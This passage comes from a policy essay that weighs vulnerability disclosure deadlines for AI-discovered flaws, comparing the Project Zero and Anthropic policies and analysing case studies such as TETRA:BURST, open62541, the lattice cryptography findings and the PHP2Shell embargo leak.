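Project Zero is shortening its limit in stages. Vendors had 81 days' notice of the 60-day limit and will have more than a year's notice of the 30-day limit. Silvanovich calls the schedule "challenging but realistic" and hopes vendors will use the time to get faster at fixing every flaw, whoever reports it. She accepts that embargoes still have some value in the short term. The team also advises vendors to plan for the sudden publication of a serious flaw, including how to protect users without a fix, because nobody can guarantee that a defender will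 find it first.

The gradual schedule addresses the worry that vendors might give up, since many of them can meet each step. It does less to address the worry that they will neglect worse flaws, because a vendor with more reports than its staff can handle will still have to choose which to fix first, and a public deadline will still influence that choice. But vendors would have the same problem at 90 days, and the remedy is to fix more flaws, which a moderately shorter deadline may encourage.

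Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadline for serious flaws in a single step, with 46 days' notice. It argues that AI has sped up fixing flaws as well as finding them, and it includes a patch or workaround with its reports where possible. Supplying a fix helps most when writing the code is the slow part, which is often not the case for a grid controller. Zorz also observes that the serious flaws now overdue had already gone unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

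Anthropic is cutting its limit faster than Project Zero, which is odd because Anthropic sends many of its reports to volunteers, while many of Project Zero's go to some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic can grant extensions, though, and open-source developers were the faster group in the 2010 study. Even so, it would have been easier to justify moving to 60 days first and publishing rediscovery figures before going further. The risk of waiting is that rediscovery could already be near the 90% in the illustration, and attackers would then learn of many flaws during the extra month.

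### Why a browser and a substation need different embargoes

A browser maker can send a fix to most users within days, so most of the time users are at risk comes before the fix exists. Suppose the browser maker finishes the fix exactly on the deadline and users update a week later. At the illustrative 90% rediscovery rate, a third party would know of the flaw for an average of about 10 days before users are safe with a 30-day deadline, and about 28 days with a 90-day deadline. The shorter embargo is clearly better, as long as the browser maker can meet it.

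Suppose a substation operator needs 180 days to install a fix, perhaps because it has to wait for a planned shutdown. Even if the fix existed on the day of the report, publishing details on day 30 would leave the operator publicly exposed for 150 days. If the manufacturer took 30 days to produce the fix, the operator would be exposed for the full 180. The next table assumes that the fix exists on the day of the report and does not reveal the flaw. The last two columns count the days, out of 180, on which somebody besides the finder, the manufacturer and the operator knows of the flaw.

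| Details published | Chance of a second finder by then, at 15% a year | The same, at 90% a year | Average days that others know, at 15% | The same, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 1.3% | 17% | 150 | 153 |
| Day 90 | 3.9% | 43% | 92 | 111 |
| Day 120 | 5.2% | 53% | 63 | 96 |
| Day 180 | 7.7% | 68% | 7 | 72 |

For the substation operator, the longest embargo, 180 days, is the safest at either rediscovery rate. At 90% a year, the rate that favours a 30-day embargo for the browser, somebody else would probably find the substation's flaw before day 180. Even so, the operator would be exposed for less than half as many days under the 180-day embargo as under a 30-day one. The exposed days would also be less dangerous on average, because one unknown finder, who might be harmless, is a smaller threat than all the attackers who read the published details.

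The advantage shrinks if attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, because the flaw is then no longer secret once the manufacturer releases the fix. The advantage can also disappear if the manufacturer delays starting work because it has 180 days. A long embargo makes sense only if the manufacturer commits to releasing the fix early and operators get the remaining time to install it, which a single deadline for both steps cannot ensure, however long it is.

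Small operators also have less reason than before to assume that nobody will attack them. At the same hearing in June, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned that poorly defended targets in water, energy and healthcare may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but that automation is likely to change this. Each day that an unpatched flaw is public therefore does more harm to the operators that are slowest to update.

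Anthropic is right to promise a separate schedule for critical infrastructure, and the calculation suggests that it should differ from the standard one by months. But the company plans to agree on that schedule with the vendor, which knows how long the fix will take to write. The policy gives operators no part in setting the date, even though they know how long the fix will take to install.

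## Flaws that utilities, banks and standards bodies cannot fix in time

Even an operator that urgently wants a fix may need months to install it, and some flaws are never fixed. Other measures can protect operators in the meantime, but they all have drawbacks.

### Why utilities update slowly

A substation controller may be running equipment that has to stay on, so it can't always be restarted overnight like an office computer. Updating one often requires a planned outage, coordination with the manufacturer and regulatory approval, which can take months or years (Larson, 2026, *Project Glasswing: What Power Companies and Grid Operators Need to Know*, POWER magazine). Safety systems, which shut a plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, are even harder to update. Engineers may have to test and recertify them after a software change, because an update that stopped them from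 working could be worse than the flaw.

Much of this equipment runs decades-old software that its maker may no longer support. Quincy Castro, the security chief at Chainguard, said that some organisations have technology that "maybe can't be touched at all" (Willing (2026), in *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). In November Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, warned that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

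North American grid rules set a timetable for assessing security fixes but no final date for installing them. Under NERC's standard CIP-007, the owner of an important control system must assess newly released fixes at least every 35 days. It then has 35 days to install the ones that apply or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. The utility chooses the dates in the plan, and one of its senior managers can extend them. Less important grid systems are exempt.

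A utility can follow this rule and still not have installed a fix when the flaw's details are published. If a vendor fixes a flaw on 25 March 2027, Anthropic would publish the full technical details on 24 April under its standard policy. The utility could take until 29 April to assess the fix, and until 3 June to install it or write a plan.

Most public measurements of patching speed cover ordinary computers and servers, and even these are patched slowly. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days after fixes came out to deal with half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of those known to be exploited. Substations probably take longer. Larson hopes that AI-written patches will greatly shorten the months that power-sector fixes have taken, but utilities would still have to wait for a planned outage to install them.

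### Why banks hesitate

Banks can update most of their computers faster than a utility can, but they are careful about changing the core systems that record balances and process payments. Many ban non-urgent changes around the end of the year, when payments peak and staff are closing the year's accounts. If Anthropic reported a severe flaw on 1 December 2027, its 30-day limit would end on 31 December, in the middle of that ban.

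Banks have a firmer patching rule than utilities do, but only for systems involved in card payments. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card data to install fixes for critical flaws within a month of release. That fits well with Anthropic's plan to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full details.

Banks have reason to be cautious about installing updates. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals. Many small banks rent their core system from a supplier that serves hundreds of others. When the supplier installs a fix, it protects all of them at once, but a mistake would reach all of them too. Until the supplier acts, a bank can do little except restrict access to the system.

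### What Anthropic's exception leaves open

For flaws in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard, Anthropic promises only that "we will work with the vendor on a remediation timeline." The company sets no maximum length for that timeline and doesn't say who sets it if Anthropic and the vendor disagree.

It is also unclear which products qualify. The wolfSSL library is in ordinary consumer devices as well as the smart grid. If Anthropic treats a flaw in the library as a normal open-source bug, the utilities that depend on it get no extra time. A flaw in a standard may require agreeing on a timeline with dozens of vendors. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting appears to apply to infrastructure too.

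The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's guidelines allow six months for flaws in hardware and embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), according to the Dutch security company Midnight Blue. Anthropic could adopt a similar default and let a coordinator extend it after hearing from operators, so that a vendor that wanted a year would have to explain why.

### Protecting operators without a fix

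For utilities that can't patch quickly, Larson recommends workarounds such as dividing the network, allowing only approved programs to run, and closer monitoring. CISA's *ICSA-26-036-03* (2026), an advisory about a flaw in an industrial communication library, recommends limiting how much of the network can reach the affected systems. These steps can work within hours, but they have drawbacks. For example, if a water company cuts a pump controller off from outside connections, an engineer may have to drive to the site to adjust it.

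| Measure | What operators gain | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Workaround | Some protection before a fix exists | Lost functions and staff time; the flaw remains, and the instructions may hint at where it is |
| Private notice during the embargo | Time to arrange staff, equipment and an outage | A greater risk of leaks; operators that nobody can identify hear nothing |
| Public advisory without technical detail | A warning that can reach everyone | Operators can't judge the danger for themselves or test whether a workaround is effective |
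| Publication in stages | Time to act between the warning and the details | Attackers can start searching as soon as the warning appears |

### TETRA:BURST

The main precedent for a long embargo on an infrastructure flaw is TETRA:BURST, a set of five flaws in the TETRA radio standard. TETRA is used in more than 100 countries and is the most common police radio system outside the United States. Power, water and transport companies also use it, sometimes to control equipment in electrical substations. Midnight Blue began studying TETRA in January 2021 and found the five flaws, two of which it rated critical. One of the critical flaws came from an encryption algorithm that had been deliberately weakened, probably because of export controls. Attackers could have listened to radio traffic or sent false commands to industrial equipment.

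| Date | Event | Days since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | Midnight Blue contacts the Dutch cyber agency | 0 |
| January 2022 | First meetings with police, intelligence agencies, vendors and ETSI, the body responsible for the standard | 18–48 |
| 2 February 2022 | A detailed preliminary advisory goes out through the Dutch agency to affected organisations and national response teams | 50 |
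| 24 July 2023 | Midnight Blue announces the flaws | 587 |
| 9 August 2023 | The embargo on technical details ends | 603 |

The process took more than three times as long as the Dutch guidelines allowed. NLnet (2023), the foundation that funded the research, attributed the length to TETRA's critical uses, the difficulty of fixing the flaws, and the difficulty of finding the many vendors and users. A 90-day limit would have ended on 14 March 2022, 40 days after the preliminary advisory. A 30-day limit would have ended on 13 January, the month Midnight Blue first met the vendors.

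The delay gave vendors time to produce software updates for three of the five flaws. For the deliberately weakened algorithm, Midnight Blue recommended adding a separate layer of end-to-end encryption or treating the radio traffic as unencrypted. The long-term remedy for the fifth flaw was to move to newer security algorithms.

The delay gave operators a chance to protect themselves by updating their radios, but Midnight Blue's account has no figures for how many did. Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue told the Dutch magazine Computable that an entire network stays vulnerable if some of its radios lack the patch.

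The long embargo only prolonged the risk for some operators. Midnight Blue and the Dutch agency couldn't identify or reach every organisation that used TETRA, and those they missed could learn of the flaws only from the public announcement. Midnight Blue says it chose the announcement date to balance these organisations' need to know against other operators' need for time to update. Any finder with an incomplete list of users faces this trade-off, which is a good reason to publish a workaround before every known operator has finished updating.

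Midnight Blue found no hard evidence that attackers used the flaws during those 19 months, but warned that most such attacks would be difficult or impossible to detect. The embargo kept the flaws from the public, but intelligence agencies, which include some of the organisations best able to exploit them, knew about them from January 2022. Their governments needed better radios for their own police but may also have wanted to listen to other countries' networks.

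The technical details came out 16 days after the announcement, and Midnight Blue decided never to publish its attack code. In 2025 the company disclosed six more TETRA flaws, some of which undermine end-to-end encryption, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. The company had recommended that kind of protection two years earlier, so some operators that followed its advice may have needed another workaround.

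TETRA's encryption algorithms were secret, and in more than 20 years nobody had published a thorough study of them, so a second discovery was probably unlikely during the embargo. Most AI-found flaws lack this protection. In an open-source library, for example, anyone can point a model at the code. Even the 16-day gap looks riskier now that AI has sped up the writing of attacks.

### open62541

A smaller case from 2026 shows how long an ordinary open-source repair can take when the code is in industrial products. The German company o6 Automation maintains open62541, a library that implements OPC UA, a standard that lets machines from different manufacturers exchange data. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer all rated high-severity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR · open62541* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Agarwal's *o6 Automation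 open62541* (2026) adds the dates of the releases and the official advisory.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | The security firm Trail of Bits reports the flaw for Anthropic | 0 |
| 9 May | The maintainer acknowledges the report | 30 |
| 22 July | Patch date in Anthropic's record | 104 |
| 27 July | o6 Automation releases fixed versions | 109 |
| 30 July | CISA publishes an advisory | 112 |
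| 17 August | Anthropic reveals its finding | 130 |
| 17 September | Fedora, a version of Linux, closes its ticket with fixed packages available | 161 |

Under Anthropic's new policy, the 30-day limit for this flaw would have ended on 9 May, the day the maintainer first acknowledged the report. The new rule on silent maintainers would have helped, because Anthropic would have contacted a coordinator on 24 April, but the coordinator would have had about two weeks to do what took o6 Automation more than three months. It is unclear whether the library would qualify for the infrastructure exception.

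The five days between Anthropic's patch date and the new releases may be the time it took to turn the corrected public code into a finished version for users. If so, attackers could have studied the correction before most users had anything to install. Fedora's fixed packages took longer. The Red Hat ticket *CVE-2026-63559 open62541* (Ganesh, 2026) shows that the work closed 52 days after the releases and a month after Anthropic revealed the flaw. Fedora is a general-purpose system whose users can update easily, so industrial devices that contain the library may well have taken longer.

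Agarwal, a researcher who had found other flaws in the library, used public sources to identify several manufacturers that shipped affected versions. He warned their security teams but did not name the manufacturers, because they were still working on fixes on 30 July. He also noticed three recent releases that seemed to lack the fixes but were missing from CISA's list of affected versions. An operator running one of those releases could have read the advisory and wrongly concluded that the release was safe.

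This case is also some evidence of rediscovery. Agarwal's notice credits two other researchers, Asher Davila and Malav Vyas, with the same two CVEs that Anthropic lists for Claude's finding. It gives no date for their discovery, so they may have found the flaw before Claude did. Somebody else had already reported one of the three issues that Agarwal reported on 7 May. One library proves little about how often rediscovery happens, but a long embargo here would have depended on several separate groups keeping quiet.

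Anthropic's entry was published with a one-sentence description and no working attack. Agarwal also withheld his demonstration code at the vendor's request. That was sensible while manufacturers were still updating their products, though the corrected source code was already public.

### When the mathematics is weak

Fixing a flaw in a standard encryption algorithm means replacing the algorithm everywhere. AI models have started to find such flaws too.

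A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm is easiest to handle if it is found before anybody depends on the algorithm. In June 2026 Anthropic told HAWK's designers about an attack on their scheme, which was a candidate for a future digital-signature standard. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. They had weeks to check the mathematics before publication, and no working system needed an update.

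Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers). On 16 November Anthropic privately shared the results with several outside cryptographers. It also told the US government. It published the results on 30 November, and the cryptographers' panel released its verdict the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

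The most important result was a method for attacking certain lattice problems with a quantum computer. When the number of structured components is fixed, its running time grows as

*n*^(O(log *n*))

where *n* measures the size of each component. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so in the long run an attacker's job gets harder more slowly as the components get bigger. The O hides a constant, though. With that constant set to 1 and *n* at 256, the value in the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the formula gives only 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. That would be alarming. The panel instead estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks.

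A bank's security team could not have worked this out from the formula. The panel told organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they could support, and design systems so they could replace an algorithm quickly. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether any improvement would make it practical. Ryan (2026) also explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

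Two weeks of private review was enough here because operators had nothing to repair before publication. Anthropic still faced a backlash, partly over its statement that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". But readers could check that claim against the papers and an independent assessment of them.

### A warning without the details

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not identify the systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that readers could not tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers.

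The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. The agency had not approved any of these methods for those networks, and it did not say that anyone had broken them. For systems that can't change yet, it suggested temporarily using larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

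Officials had good reason not to wait for a complete solution. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems, and until 2031 to protect digital signatures. No ordinary embargo could last that long. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Replacing the encryption protects only future messages, so each month of delay adds to the data an adversary may eventually read.

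But an instruction specific enough to follow can reveal the flaw. On the day of the warning, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods the NSA wanted removed with those it still accepted. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Officials have not confirmed this. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautioned that the NSA usually approves only one method of each type, so a method missing from its list is not necessarily insecure.

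Other experts gave conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, said readers were making too much of the announcements. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). As Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reported the guesses about elliptic curves, on which the currency relies.

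Britain gave more useful information a day later, also without naming an algorithm. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for its most important systems, which gave banks a date they could plan around. If the US agencies had included the same facts on the first day, they could have prevented much of the confusion at little risk.

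The confusion creates practical problems for infrastructure. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that organisations will rush to replace their encryption without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and take important systems offline. He complains that NIST's statement named no affected algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that agencies in Britain and Australia and eight technology companies had joined the call for a faster switch. But a utility still had no way to work out which of its devices to replace first.

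Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. A group like the lattice panel could do this without revealing an attack, by studying the secret discoveries and publishing only its judgement of how urgent they are and which kinds of system should change first. Naming the systems would still help attackers a little, but Valsorda's post had already pointed them towards elliptic curves.

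Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the flaws existed, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Their joint statement named no algorithms. According to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported the next day that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. The NSA has proposed security clearances and a "first look" at the findings for any work that continues. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

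If the NSA got the first look at a weakness, it would know before the people who maintain the standard, and it might prefer to exploit the flaw. The NSA can reasonably argue that publishing an attack before anyone can replace the algorithm would be dangerous. But replacing the encryption in a power grid takes years, and halting the research at American laboratories may delay rediscovery by only months, because researchers in other countries can continue it and downloadable models are nearly as capable.

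## Keeping the embargo, ending it early and publishing

Most AI-found flaws are ordinary bugs in open-source code, and few are as far-reaching as a weakness in a standard encryption method. The ordinary bugs are difficult to handle because there are so many. Anthropic publishes a count of its findings at each stage, last updated on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
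| Candidate | 37,966 | A Claude model has flagged a possible flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm has tried to reproduce it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm has decided that it is real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainer has received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer has released a fix, as far as Anthropic knows |

Not all the reports went through every stage, because 3,225 skipped the firms' review. The reports went to 680 projects, whose maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws. Many of the reports were new, so the other 88% cannot all be counted as failures to fix.

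Suppose that the total number of reports doubles every *D* days and that every maintainer takes exactly *L* days to release a fix. The share fixed at any moment is then

2^(−*L*/*D*)

If reports double every 30 days and each fix takes 90 days, only 12.5% of reports will have been fixed, even though no maintainer has missed a 90-day deadline. Anthropic's reports have probably grown more slowly. It had 23,019 candidates in May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), and that number did not double in the next five months. Anthropic also admits that some serious reports are overdue. The 12% is therefore probably due both to recent reports and to slow repairs. A fairer measure would be the share of each month's reports that maintainers fixed within 90 days, which Anthropic could calculate from its own records.

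A fix also doesn't protect operators until they hear about it and install it. Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE records by November, so most of the 629 fixed flaws probably had none. Some had a GitHub advisory instead, and some had no advisory. A utility that searches its equipment for known CVE numbers would miss many of these fixes.

### Helping maintainers keep up

Maintainers differ in how many reports they want, and Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large number.

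Pacing reports can leave some flaws secret and unfixed for longer. Suppose a laboratory has found forty severe flaws in a project that can fix ten a month. If the laboratory sends all forty at once with a 30-day deadline, thirty become public without a fix. If it sends ten a month, the maintainers can fix them all in time, but they hear about the last ten only after 90 days. Those ten could stay secret and unfixed for 120 days, longer than the 90-day limit that Anthropic is dropping.

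Reporting flaws gradually is still better than publishing thirty unfixed ones. But Anthropic has not announced a maximum wait. It should at least report the most dangerous flaws first and move a flaw up the queue if someone else finds it.

Anthropic supplies patches or workarounds where it can. It also offers free scans to critical open-source projects and six months of its Claude Ultra subscription to eligible maintainers, and it partners with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. The subscription could help maintainers write fixes faster, but the scans will mostly produce more reports, and somebody still has to decide whether each fix is safe to release. Paying maintainers for that work is likely to help more.

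The first 30-day extensions for reports that are already overdue run out on 16 December. Anthropic plans to publish those reports on its dashboard under the policy that starts on 1 January 2027. If it publishes them all at the start of January, banks will learn of a batch of serious unfixed flaws just after their year-end ban on changes, with many staff still on holiday. Spreading publication over several weeks would be easier on operators, and starting with the flaws that have a workaround would give them a way to respond.

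### When secrecy should end early

An embargo can stop being useful before its deadline. The table suggests who should decide in each case and who most needs a warning.

| Event | Who should decide | Who to warn first |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw | The vendor, with the finder's seven-day limit as a backstop | Operators under attack, then all others, with a workaround |
| Details leak before the fix is ready | The vendor or maintainer, after consulting the finder | Companies that distribute the fix or can block attacks |
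| A public code change reveals the flaw | The maintainer, who can label the change as a security fix | Makers of products that contain the code |
| Someone else publishes the flaw | Nobody can stop it; the finder can only choose whether to add details | Operators, with a workaround |

The finders' rules for these events cover only what the finders publish. They don't apply to the other companies that hold an unreleased fix, and in October 2026 one of those companies released a fix hours before everyone else.

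A rumour of a leak is a weak reason to end an embargo, because ending it early may mean announcing a flaw before users can install a fix. Someone first has to check whether the leak is real and whether it would help an attacker.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

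An outside audit found one of the PHP flaws in 2024, when nobody knew how to take over a server with it. Every fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many add-ons. PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. A bug that looks harmless may become exploitable once AI models can search for ways to use it. This is a reason to fix even the findings that curl's team judged to be real bugs but not vulnerabilities.

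On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported both flaws. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them, which is further evidence of rediscovery, although Calif and OpenAI were working together. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The fix took 71 days. Under the 60-day rule that Project Zero will adopt in February, the details would have been due for publication on 10 October, 11 days before the fix was ready.

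| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 19 October | Rumours appear on social media |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate on forums; Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October | The company Chainguard releases the fix more than six hours early; PHP then releases it to everyone, a day ahead of its original plan |
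| 22 October | Cloudflare has counted millions of attempted attacks |
| 26 October | Attackers have broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody has reported mass attacks |

Coordination had worked well until the last few days. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) called the earlier work in some ways a model for security researchers and AI companies. Forum posts then gave the flaws a severity score of 10 out of 10, although the true score was 9.2. *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware) reports that at least one person who spread the news did not know about the embargo. Calif deleted its video, but copies kept circulating, which the PHP Foundation said sped up other people's attempts to build an attack.

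The PHP team could not release the fix as soon as the rumours began because other groups were still packaging it for users, so it brought the release forward by a day. That seems a reasonable compromise, given that the team checked several of the supposed attacks circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, argued that reports of attacks justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. Even if they had, Chainguard could have pressed PHP to release the fix to everyone. By acting alone, it protected its own customers a few hours sooner and let attackers study the fix while all other users waited.

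It is hard to tell how much harm Chainguard's early release did. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before PHP's announcement, but the video was already circulating by then, so the release may have caused few of them. Future embargo agreements should specify who can approve an early release and what evidence they need.

### Shutdowns and attacks

On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The Netherlands switched off DigiD, the login system for its public services, and Finland took down all its public government web services, according to *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響* (林, 2026). *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026) reported that British, EU and US agencies had advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia,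 shut down several systems and finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC the next day, according to *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (EconoTimes, 2026). Banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline.

Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the flaws became public, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October. Thomas Caspers of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said that during the planning before the release, the agency had expected attackers to be much faster.

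Some attacks later succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported break-ins on decoy servers. OffSeq, a threat-tracking service, has since listed compromised devices made by Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls many companies use. If OffSeq is right, some victims may not have known that their devices contained PHP.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that the response had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show which view is right, because nobody could attack a site that was offline, and filters protected many of those that stayed up. The harm from shutting down also varied. Readers can manage without Wikipedia for a few hours, but someone who needs DigiD or a bank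 that day may have no alternative. Organisations had to decide while a false severity score and fake attacks were circulating, so some probably shut down more than they needed to.

### Whom PHP warned in advance

PHP publishes source code, which other groups turn into the versions that most people install. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, of the PHP Foundation, says the team gave the fix early to groups that distribute PHP, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat. He says OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where PHP's team knew nobody, and Cloudflare and other companies prepared filters that could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.

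These were good choices because each company could protect many other organisations. A filter at Cloudflare could shield a small water utility's website on the first day, even if the utility had never heard of the flaw. An ordinary bank could have protected only itself, so there was less reason to give it the technical details.

An organisation's size was also a poor guide to whether it would leak. The mistaken video came from the firm that had reported the flaws, and the early fix came from a software distributor. Nobody has publicly traced a leak to one of the large hosts, though the source of the first rumours is still unclear.

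Banks and utilities would still have benefited from a private notice a day or two before the fix was released, naming the product and giving the release time and likely urgency. They could have looked for their PHP servers and arranged for staff to be available. Instead, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had installed. The notice might have leaked, but the public heard about the flaws early anyway from worse sources.

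Companies that build PHP into their own products were harder to reach. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that on 22 October many of them were still checking which of their products had the flaws. Their customers could not install a fix until the manufacturer had prepared one. For software in grid equipment, a coordinator should try to involve the equipment manufacturers before the release, even if it can find only the largest.

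Some servers will stay vulnerable whatever anyone does. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP no longer supports. The team helped get fixes to some of the old versions too, but Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

An embargo can fail without its members knowing, as may have happened with the attempted attack on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to that day, two days before the rumours. Amazon may have recognised the attempt only later, when it knew what to look for. If it knew at the time, the PHP team needed to be told immediately, because an attack was a much better reason to hurry than anything on social media.

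### Whether to delay the details after a fix

Anthropic plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to install the fix. Project Zero has dropped its own delay because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, and Silvanovich argues that withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. She calls the assumption that attackers will strike immediately "reasonable, though imperfect".

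PHP2Shell supports much of this. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said his team built a working attack in less than a day. Dusch also said that anyone can now turn a fix into an attack much faster than before, even when the fix is available only in compiled form. But an expert team's success doesn't show that every criminal can do the same. The millions of attempts in the first day seem to have achieved very little, and several of the supposed attacks Dusch examined worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP. Most attackers probably needed days to turn the fix into an attack, which is longer than Project Zero assumes but much shorter than Anthropic's 30 days.

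Anthropic has not published evidence that its delay prevents attacks. The case for it depends on how many attackers need the published details and how quickly operators update. Suppose a share *q* of attackers can work out the flaw from the fix immediately, and the rest have to wait for the details. If an operator takes *T* days to install the fix and the finder withholds the details for *w* days, the delay reduces the operator's exposure to attack by

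(1 − *q*) × min(*w*, *T*) / *T*

where min(*w*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. The next table gives the reduction for a 30-day delay.

| Time to install the fix | If half of attackers can use the fix | If 90% can |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 10% |
| 30 days | 50% | 10% |
| 90 days | 17% | 3.3% |
| 180 days | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The delay helps operators that update within a month the most, and does very little for a substation that needs six months. A delay long enough for the substation would help only if few attackers could learn the flaw from the fix. That may be true of a sealed controller whose manufacturer sends updates only to its customers, but it is much less likely for open-source code.

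Withholding the details can also make it harder for slow operators to protect themselves. A utility that can't update for months may need to know which network traffic to block, how to recognise an attack, and whether its workaround covers every route to the flaw. Project Zero's approach gives the utility that information sooner, but it also publishes details that attackers could use.

The finder should publish advice on protection and detection with the fix, or earlier if attacks have begun. The working attack and the steps for reproducing the flaw can wait, since few operators need them. Some protective advice will hint at the flaw, but once the fix is public, capable attackers can usually learn more from the fix itself.

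### What operators need from an advisory

An advisory should first let operators find out whether the flaw affects them. It should list the affected versions and any known products that contain the code, and note if the list is incomplete.

| Operator's question | What the advisory should provide |
|---|---|
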